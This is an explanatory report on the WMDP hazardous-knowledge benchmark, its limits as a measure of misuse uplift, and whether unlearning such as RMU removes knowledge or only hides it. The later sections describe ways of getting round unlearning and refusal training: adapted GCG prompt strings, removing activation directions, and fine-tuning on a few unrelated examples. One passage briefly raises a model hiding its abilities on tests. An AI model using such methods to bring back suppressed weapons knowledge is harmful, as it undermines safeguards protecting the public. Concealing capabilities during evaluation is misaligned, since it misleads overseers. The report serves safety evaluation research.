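# WMDP and unlearning: the dispute over whether they measure real misuse risk

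## What does WMDP test, and what is a score meant to show?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public test of how much a language model knows about subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in March 2024 with a group of academics and technical consultants. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes both the test and a method for removing the knowledge it covers from a model. Two disputes followed, one over whether a high score means that a model would help a real attacker, and the other over whether a model that scores low after such treatment has lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

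In October 2023, a White House executive order called for an investigation of whether AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or mount cyberattacks. Governments and the large AI developers were already building tests for this. Li and colleagues objected that these tests were private, laborious and narrow. For example, a developer might check whether its model could guide someone through making a biological weapon from start to finish, or hack well enough to copy its own parameters elsewhere. Such a test covers only a few routes to harm, so a model doing poorly on it gives little assurance about the others. Outside researchers also cannot develop remedies against a test they cannot see. WMDP, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, runs automatically and is open to anyone.

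Their proposed remedy was unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. The technique developed out of work on privacy, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) still describes privacy and data removal as the main focus of existing research. Unlearning could also help with safety. Developers normally train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", inputs that get past the refusal. If a model lacked the harmful knowledge, it could not provide it even when jailbroken.

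The unlearning method in the paper, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Outsiders who have the model's parameters, or weights, can also use fine-tuning to put the knowledge back. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, but people can use a closed-weight model only through its developer's service, and the developer can apply unlearning as the last step before anyone uses it. Li and colleagues based their case on closed-weight models and conceded that malicious actors could easily restore the lost information in an open-weight model.

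WMDP has two versions. The Center for AI Safety's announcement post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes the first, which has 4,157 questions and came with an unlearning method called CUT. The revised version, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2024, has 3,668 questions and came with a later unlearning method called RMU.

### What the questions cover

More than half of the test's questions are on cybersecurity (1,987), with 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. For each field, the writers started with a threat model, which describes the steps an attacker would have to complete, and then wrote questions that might come up during those steps. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

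The biology questions follow the steps from choosing an agent, through rounds of design, building and testing, to releasing it. They deal mostly with agents that could cause a pandemic. Their topics include the history of biological weapons, experiments that make known pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and viral vectors (altered viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy).

The cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from scouting a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Only 20 questions concern scouting, while 1,242 concern finding flaws in software and preparing code to exploit them, which the writers consider often the hardest stage. Many of the 1,242 ask the model to interpret a piece of code or network traffic, so this part of the test measures skill as well as knowledge. The chemistry questions range from obtaining materials to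 deployment, and the largest group, 127, covers the general science of the substances.

The testing software takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, without having the model write an answer, so random guessing earns 25%. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 63.7% on biology, 44.0% on cybersecurity and 45.8% on chemistry. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included as an upper bound, scored 82.2%, 55.3% and 64.7%.

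### The proxy design

The questions that would best test for dangerous weapons knowledge should not be published, so WMDP relies on a proxy. Its questions cover knowledge that is more specialised than textbook science but less dangerous than instructions for a weapon.

Knowledge qualifies for that band if it is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something hazardous. Research on enhancing existing pathogens, for instance, is a precursor to creating new ones. In chemistry, questions on a single topic can range from harmless to sensitive, and the writers chose close neighbours of the sensitive ones. A cyberweapon has several components, such as a payload and a means of infection, and removing knowledge of these from a model should make it less able to produce the whole weapon. Where a component had both offensive and defensive uses, the writers preferred the mainly offensive material,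 because removing knowledge of biosafety protocols, for example, would make a model less useful to legitimate users without making it safer.

Experts then flagged any questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. In biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay, two more experts judged each question. Lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

All this makes the test safe to publish, but the test relies on the assumption that a model with knowledge of the neighbouring material tends to have knowledge of the dangerous material too, and that removing one removes much of the other.

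Li and colleagues also anticipated a more basic objection, that the main obstacle for a would-be bioterrorist may be obtaining reagents and equipment, not a lack of knowledge. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that obstacle, that some kinds of knowledge offer a way around it, and that knowing about worse agents raises the expected harm even if the obstacle remains. They added that some biology questions touch on tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a failed experiment, which is hard to put into words and which people mostly learn by doing. It is doubtful that a written question with four options can capture much of this knowledge.

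### What the authors claim for a score

By Li and colleagues' account, WMDP is better at ruling out risk than at establishing it. They argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

The WMDP paper lists limitations that weaken its claims about both high and low scores. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data, so a model that has memorised a sentence can do as well as one that understands the subject. The test is static, while threats change. It contains no end-to-end task, and it cannot show whether a model would give an attacker the right information in a usable form when it was needed. The paper also warns that relying on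 WMDP alone after unlearning may give a false sense of safety, which weakens the claim about low scores, supposedly the firmer of the two.

Policymakers would most like to know a different quantity, uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful or dual-use task (one with both good and bad applications) with an AI model than with other resources. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists those other resources as search engines, openly available documents and ordinary software. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the term is also used for beneficial gains.

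WMDP has no human participants and no comparison with a search engine, so it does not measure uplift, and Li and colleagues do not claim that it does. They write that the questions on the building stage of a biological weapon consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find through routine online sources. A model's correct answers to those questions may therefore give a user no information beyond what a search would provide.

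WMDP's developers propose a modest use for a high score. A model that scores above some threshold, which they don't specify, could go on to fuller testing, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help out of it) by biosecurity experts. In a draft of its risk management framework, xAI (2025) gave 65% as an example threshold for the biology part, alongside a reference score of 82.2%. A 65% threshold would no longer separate one model from another, since the four open models listed in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) have biology scores from 78.1% to 86.4%.

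We should expect that crowding if WMDP largely tracks general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general progress, compared models' WMDP accuracy with their overall capability and found correlations of 87.5% for biology, 81.1% for chemistry and 86.0% for cybersecurity. The study interprets this as a sign that more capable models are more likely to hold knowledge that people could misuse. This is not a serious flaw in a tripwire, since the capable models are the ones worth testing further, but it means that a rise in the score from one model generation to the next is weak evidence of any danger specific to weapons.

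### The check on 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested the proxy's central assumption in one field, biology. While assembling that part of the benchmark, they had removed 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B on the withheld and public questions before and after applying RMU. Both times, its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones.

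This evidence supports the view that WMDP tracks knowledge of more sensitive material, at least as written questions test it, and that unlearning aimed at publishable topics also lowers accuracy on private questions. If accuracy had fallen on the public questions but stayed high on the private ones, WMDP would have failed as a proxy for that knowledge.

Li and colleagues draw a larger conclusion from this experiment, however, citing it as a demonstration that "models with lower performance on WMDP are less capable for malicious use". The experiment compared one small model's scores on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions, one public and one private, before and after one treatment. It did not test malicious use or any stand-in for it, such as a person attempting a harmless laboratory task with the model's help. Both sets also came from the same writing process, so any quirk that made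 the public questions easy to guess could have made the private ones easy to guess too. The scores would then have agreed for a reason unrelated to weapons.

### How much guessing can earn

The quirk is real, at least in the public set. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) needed a trustworthy measure of biological knowledge for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering (removing chosen texts before a model is trained), so they audited the biology part before using it. They found that always picking the longest answer, without reading the question, scores 46%. This may simply be because people who write test questions tend to qualify the correct option carefully and put less effort into the wrong ones.

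O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20. Leaked answers probably don't explain the score of the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

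Zephyr-7B gives a sense of the scale. Its 63.7% on biology is 38.7 points above chance. The longest-answer rule, at 46%, is 21 points above chance. So the rule alone reaches

(46 − 25) / (63.7 − 25) = 21 / 38.7 ≈ 54%

of the model's margin. That is what guessing could earn. It does not show that Zephyr-7B guessed, and the model may well have known the answers to many questions whose correct option happened to be the longest.

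The same caution applies to the 405 questions. A model that picks the only true statement out of four about virology has used knowledge, even if it never saw the question, so the audit probably removed some sound questions too. Results for other models suggest that shortcuts inflate scores but don't fully account for them. For the last column below, O'Brien and colleagues used the 1,076 questions whose answers can be judged separately. They had the model rate each answer without seeing the others, and took the one it rated most likely.

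| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The remaining 868 | Answers rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Unfiltered model trained by O'Brien and colleagues | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

Dropping the guessable questions lowers each model's score by 8 to 10 points and leaves all of them well above 25%. Rating the answers separately lowers scores much more, but that format is also harder, so some of the drop would occur even on a flawless test.

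Evidence on the other parts of WMDP is thin. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in cybersecurity. The correct answer was the longest for 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose after an attempt to undo unlearning, against one of the 7 other questions in the comparison (14%).

Guessable answers make low scores, as well as high ones, harder to interpret. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the biology part, about 15 points below what always picking the longest answer would score. A test-taker who had only forgotten the subject, but could still spot a carefully worded option, should score higher.

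## Does a high score mean that a model would help a real attacker?

Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as knowledge. If most would-be attackers lack the first three, a model that could answer every question in WMDP might help them very little. Li and colleagues gave three replies to this objection, and each has a weakness.

Automation and outsourcing could well make the physical obstacles easier to overcome, but nobody can tell from a model's test score when that might happen. Some knowledge helps people get past those obstacles, such as knowing the weaknesses in how DNA orders are screened, but only some of the questions test knowledge of this kind.

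Knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected harm only if the damage from a successful attack rises by a larger factor than the chance of success falls. That may not happen, because a more dangerous agent may also be harder to make.

Together, the three replies justify a test of knowledge, but they don't quantify how much more an attacker would gain from a model that scores 90% than from one that scores 60%.

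### A science quiz near its ceiling

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Parts of WMDP were among the three most common public benchmarks. Ho and Berg thought many of WMDP's questions resembled a science quiz more than the problems people face in a laboratory, possibly because its makers designed it to support research on unlearning.

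They preferred the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions are about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and the writers aimed for ones that an internet search would not answer. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

WMDP was also saturated by then, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly distinguish them. Scores published since then show the same problem. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports 90.0% on biology, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity. The previous model, Grok 4.5, scored 90.9% on biology. The difference is about 11 questions out of 1,273, far too few to show which model is more dangerous.

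It is also unclear what action a score of 90% would trigger. xAI uses WMDP as one of its safety-threshold tests and places Grok 4.6 below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge, with "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also calls that model's knowledge "sub-threshold". Yet both models score far above the 65% that xAI once gave as an example threshold for biology. The framework that xAI (2025) updated in December lists WMDP among its benchmarks but sets no threshold score for it. Its only published criterion for biological and chemical risk is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which measures refusal rather than knowledge.

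Other developers differ in whether they still use WMDP. Amazon's safety report on a smaller model, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), still includes the biology and chemistry parts. Anthropic seems to have relied on other tests by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists ten biological and chemical tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, including VCT and a trial with human participants, but not WMDP. Some developers still run WMDP alongside harder tests, but there is little sign that a high score affects their decisions.

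Models can keep improving after a test is saturated, meaning that they score close to its maximum. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate which test items still separate strong models from weak ones, and found that many biology tasks no longer do. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, at least in theory, bear on real-world risk, and a saturated test will miss most of those gains.

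### Hands and laboratories

A harder test would still leave out physical skill in the lab. Ho and Berg distinguish one kind of tacit knowledge, the bodily skill that people acquire by doing experiments. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that someone who has never used a pipette may measure tiny volumes badly or contaminate the tip by touching it to a bottle. Learning to avoid such mistakes often takes months alongside experienced scientists. Multiple-choice questions can't test this skill, and neither can a trial in which people only write plans.

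A real attacker would also need access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg quote virologists who say the facilities for making synthetic viruses are expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. The tests that developers ran in 2025 covered laboratory access marginally at best.

Ho and Berg still didn't conclude that the risk was negligible. They noted that virologists don't seem to consider physical skill a much bigger obstacle than the others, and that many people can already use suitable laboratories. Some tacit knowledge can also be put into words, and models were doing well on tests of that knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified. They thought the tests weren't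 strong evidence that amateurs could now build a weapon, but they saw no good reason to dismiss the possibility.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Finding out whether models help people with physical work requires a laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

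The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measure RNA. They received a goal for each task but no procedure, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

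The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, the model group would do at least this well about 76% of the time.

Other results looked better for the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Because so few people had finished the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues added a post-hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share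 of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

### What nine completions can rule out

The main result depends on only the nine people who finished. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

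Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they did not double the odds of success.

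Records of the participants' activity help explain the result. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in seeing how a procedure is done.

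More than half of the internet group in Hong and colleagues' study managed cell culture with no mentor and no model. The researchers had expected novices to find it hard, since people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. People can apparently learn some tacit skills from videos and repeated attempts, even when those skills seem to need an apprenticeship.

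The trial also made several things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory already stocked with materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The Planned Obsolescence essay proposes a stricter test, in which each participant would get $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory, and would have to buy the equipment, find the procedure and produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. On the other hand, a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, more training and stronger motivation, all of which could make a model's help more useful.

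Models have also improved since then. The participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they beat every human expert score on its tests of expert-level biology knowledge. Their results on tasks they had to carry out by themselves were strong but less conclusive. The 5.2% is therefore not an estimate for current models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst case even for the models of 2025.

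The trial still shows that a model can do very well on WMDP without clearly increasing the number of novices who finish a laboratory workflow. The model group had access to Gemini 2.5 models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the models whose WMDP scores Ho and Berg used to show that the test was nearly saturated. A high score therefore doesn't by itself imply a large uplift. The trial can't show whether higher scores go with more uplift in general, because it did not compare models with low and high scores.

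### Why written tasks give a different answer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), including WMDP's first author, Nathaniel Li, studied the same kind of question entirely on computers in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and found a large effect. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer tasks, usually one each and under one condition. The study used eight sets of tasks, including VCT, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

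Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no models had also been scored on four of the task sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

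Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which explains much of the gap between the two studies. A written task requires only an answer, so a novice can do well by submitting what the model produced and may do worse by changing it. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the model's instructions, notice when something has gone wrong, and work out whether the fault lies in the advice or in their own technique.

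The comparison groups also differed. Uplift depends on what people can do without a model. VCT's questions were deliberately chosen so that searching would not solve them, so a novice with only a search engine scores very low. A model had less to add in Hong's study, because instructions for growing cells are easy to find online and participants could try again as often as they liked.

It is tempting to put the whole difference down to physical bottlenecks, but a bottleneck does not necessarily shrink the relative gain. Take an invented project with two independent hurdles. A model raises the chance of clearing the knowledge hurdle from 20% to 80%, and the chance of clearing the manual one stays at 10%. The chance of finishing goes from

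0.2 × 0.1 = 2% to 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%.

That is still a fourfold gain, but in groups of 77 it means about two people finishing in one group and six in the other, a difference that a trial could easily miss. So a low completion rate in both groups can hide a real effect.

Low numbers alone probably don't explain the difference between the two studies, however. The interval for Hong's core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62, well below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found. The results don't contradict each other, because completing a workflow and answering questions accurately are different outcomes. But the gap suggests that much of the advantage seen on written questions disappeared in the lab, either because novices could already find what they needed on the internet or because the models' advice failed on the details.

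Neither study used WMDP as a task. WMDP's questions are closer to the ones Zhang and colleagues used, but easier. Li and colleagues themselves say that people can readily look up much of the material on building a weapon. A high WMDP score is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than a high VCT score, even for written work.

### The defence of cheap tests

SecureBio, which builds such benchmarks and had staff among WMDP's authors, makes the case for still using them in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by Jasper Götting. Götting agrees that laboratory trials give stronger evidence, but counts only the one by Hong and colleagues as large enough so far. He estimates that a well-powered trial costs millions of dollars, while a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands to develop and a fraction of that to run on each new model. Researchers might manage one trial a year,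 and the models they test are out of date by the time they publish the results.

Götting also argues that tests can help to rule capabilities out. If a model does badly and clearly lacks certain knowledge, there is less reason to fear the corresponding risk. This holds only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability, for instance by giving it web search, training it further on relevant material and writing good prompts. A model might also recognise the test and hide what it can do. He adds that wrongly declaring a model safe would be much worse than raising a false alarm.

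WMDP can no longer serve this purpose for the leading models, because they don't score low on it. A low score could still be informative for a small model, or for one that has undergone unlearning, provided that the unlearning really removed the hazardous knowledge.

His most interesting proposal is to calibrate tests against trials. Researchers could search a trial's records for points where a model's advice helped or failed a participant, then check whether a benchmark on the same technique shows the same strengths and weaknesses. If it does, they could use the benchmark to estimate uplift for later models without running a new trial for each one. Hong and colleagues recorded their participants' chats and searches, so the material for a first attempt exists.

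This is a good answer to the charge that tests are useless, but researchers have yet to do the work it describes. Götting himself writes that the link between test scores and potential for harm is "poorly understood". WMDP would also be a poor test to calibrate. If most current models score around 90%, differences in their scores can't reflect differences in how much they help people. A test of troubleshooting has a better chance of doing so, because models' scores on it still vary.

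### Cyber misuse

Cyberattacks lack most of these physical obstacles, since a model with the right tools can carry out many of the steps itself. It is not known whether WMDP-Cyber scores predict how much a model would help with a real attack. Neither Li and colleagues nor xAI tested this, and the check against withheld questions covered only biology. xAI's own figures give some reason to doubt it. Grok 4.6 scores 90.1% on WMDP-Cyber but only 39.8% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications inside a sealed environment. The two percentages are not on a common scale, but the second test is much closer to what an attacker does. A useful study would give the same tools to several models with different WMDP-Cyber scores and check whether the scores predict which models can complete an attack in a test environment.

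## Does unlearning remove the knowledge or only hide it?

After RMU, Zephyr-7B does little better than chance on WMDP's biology questions. Either the model has lost the knowledge, or its weights still contain it and something stops the model from using it. If the knowledge is only hidden, anyone who finds a way around the obstruction can recover it, much as a jailbreak gets around a refusal.

In principle, a developer could test directly whether unlearning removed the knowledge by training a second model from scratch without the forget set (the texts whose content the model should lose) and comparing the two. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that this is computationally infeasible for modern language models, so researchers use indirect tests. The most informative ones check for recovery, the return of accuracy on the unlearned questions after a later change to the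 model or its input. If accuracy returns after a change that added no relevant information, the model never lost the knowledge.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations on hazardous text and its usual activations on everything else.

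The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference and trains another copy. Before training, the developer picks one layer and draws a random direction u, a vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout. A constant c sets how far along that direction the activations should go. On forget-set text, training penalises the squared distance between the updated model's activations and the point c·u:

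L_forget = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

On the retain set, the texts on which the model should stay unchanged, training penalises the squared distance from the frozen model's activations:

L_retain = average over tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The total is

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

where a larger α protects general ability more strongly, at the price of weaker unlearning. Training adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it.

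RMU picks the direction u at random, so it has no meaning. Li and colleagues' earlier method, CUT, pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered, and that CUT worked because it made the activations larger. Later layers have trouble processing activations of that size, so RMU also makes them large.

Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the WMDP biology questions as the forget set for biology, and passages from GitHub as the forget set for cybersecurity. The retain set was Wikipedia text. They did not train on the questions themselves when applying RMU, so scores could fall only if the effect of training on these texts carried over to the questions. They did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

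They tried RMU on three open models and used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

This was much better than the alternatives at the time. Of three older methods, the one that lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score the most brought it down only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's MMLU score to 51.2%.

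Li and colleagues also tested whether the unlearned model still held knowledge that its answers didn't show. They used half of the questions to train linear probes, simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's activations, and tested them on the other half. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then tried two reworded questions with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B within 50 steps. The unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

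Two prompts are a small sample. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that, since RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

### Noise on top of the knowledge

Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai looked inside the unlearned Zephyr-7B in July 2024 and found that this was mostly right. When the model meets hazardous text, RMU floods its activations with noise along a particular direction, and everything downstream turns incoherent. Blocking that direction brought biology accuracy back to 54.2%, according to Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. By their measurements the model scored 64.4% before RMU and 29.9% after it (slightly different from Li and colleagues' figures), so the share of the loss recovered was

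(54.2 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 24.3 / 34.5 ≈ 70%.

The other 30% did not return when the noise was removed, which suggested that unlearning also had a deeper effect. That effect now looks small, at least in biology. Łucki and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer and got 64.7%, slightly above the original score.

The noise also explains why RMU did so well on the earlier checks. A probe reads activations, so it will fail if noise covers them, even if the weights still contain the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues add that this kind of noise defeats standard GCG by default, so a failed attack is misleading. After they adapted GCG to RMU, a single optimised string placed before the questions raised accuracy to 53.9%.

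### Ten unrelated examples

Under the strict standard proposed by Łucki and colleagues, unlearning has failed if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has almost nothing to do with the missing knowledge. Training on the hazardous material itself would prove little, because the model could learn the knowledge from that material. If accuracy returns after training on unrelated data, the model must have kept the knowledge.

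They also asked whether unlearning was better than ordinary refusal training. For comparison, they trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same topics. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that teaches a model to prefer one response over another. They also included another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the model less likely to give the answers it should forget. Under WMDP's usual scoring, a model could not get a low score merely by declining to answer.

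| Change made | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

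The fine-tuning row is the most striking. The ten examples came from the retain set, which by construction leaves out the hazardous topics. RMU's share of the gap recovered was

(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 ≈ 92%.

The same calculation gives about 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO. On this test, RMU, which was designed to remove knowledge, was less robust than training that only teaches a model to refuse. With more retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

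RMU hid answers better than DPO when Łucki and colleagues tried to read them from the inner layers, before the model had finished processing the question. The best layer of the DPO model gave 48.2% accuracy in their table (their text says 56%), against 31.8% for RMU. But this test, like the linear probes, examines activations, which RMU scrambles by design. The test shows that RMU hides the knowledge in a different place from refusal training, and the fine-tuning result shows that a little more training brings it back.

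NPO was the hardest to reverse on most of the tests, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of "deep unlearning" in it. It also reduced general performance more, with MMLU accuracy falling to 52.1%, compared with 57.1% for RMU.

### Recovering facts that nobody supplied

Fine-tuning on general biology leaves some doubt, because the boundary between general and hazardous biology is blurry. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test designed to remove that doubt. By its definition, if a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should look no different from how they would have looked had the year been 1949. Any trace of the right answer means that some information remains.

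Deeb and Roger tested whether supposedly unlearned facts remained in a model by retraining it on most of them and then checking whether it recovered the rest. The facts were meant to be independent, so that nobody could work out one from the others. If the model also recovered the held-back facts, which the retraining could not have taught it, then the retraining had undone a general suppression of the facts.

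The experiment tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using dates of historical events, groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy in every case. Making RMU more aggressive did not prevent this recovery. On the historical dates, accuracy came back even after unlearning had reduced the model's score on material it was supposed to keep to 25%.

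The 88% is not comparable with the 92% above. It divides the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, and it takes no account of guessing. If the original model scored 60% (an invented figure), 88% of that would be 52.8%, and the share recovered of the margin above chance would be

(52.8 − 25) / (60 − 25) ≈ 79%.

That is still most of it.

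Deeb and Roger found one exception when they fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then had it unlearn them. RMU still hid these facts without removing them, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Perhaps facts learned in brief fine-tuning are easier to remove than those learned in the original training. If so, experiments that unlearn newly taught facts, as some do, will overstate how thorough unlearning is.

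Recovering information with Deeb and Roger's test shows that it was still in the model. They caution that failing to recover it would not show that it was gone, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model.

### The closed-weight reply

None of this contradicts what Li and colleagues said about open-weight models. Their own paper reported that, in an experiment with CUT on Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored accuracy on WMDP-Cyber. They say RMU was meant for closed-weight models. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service, and a malicious customer could use this to add hazardous knowledge or bring it out. The developer can run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, so the customer never fine-tunes an unlearned model.

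The reply counters most of the results in the table above. Fine-tuning, removing directions and removing weights all require control of the model after unlearning, and Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they gave themselves more access than RMU was built to withstand. Anyone could type their optimised text into a closed model, but finding that text required access to the model's internals.

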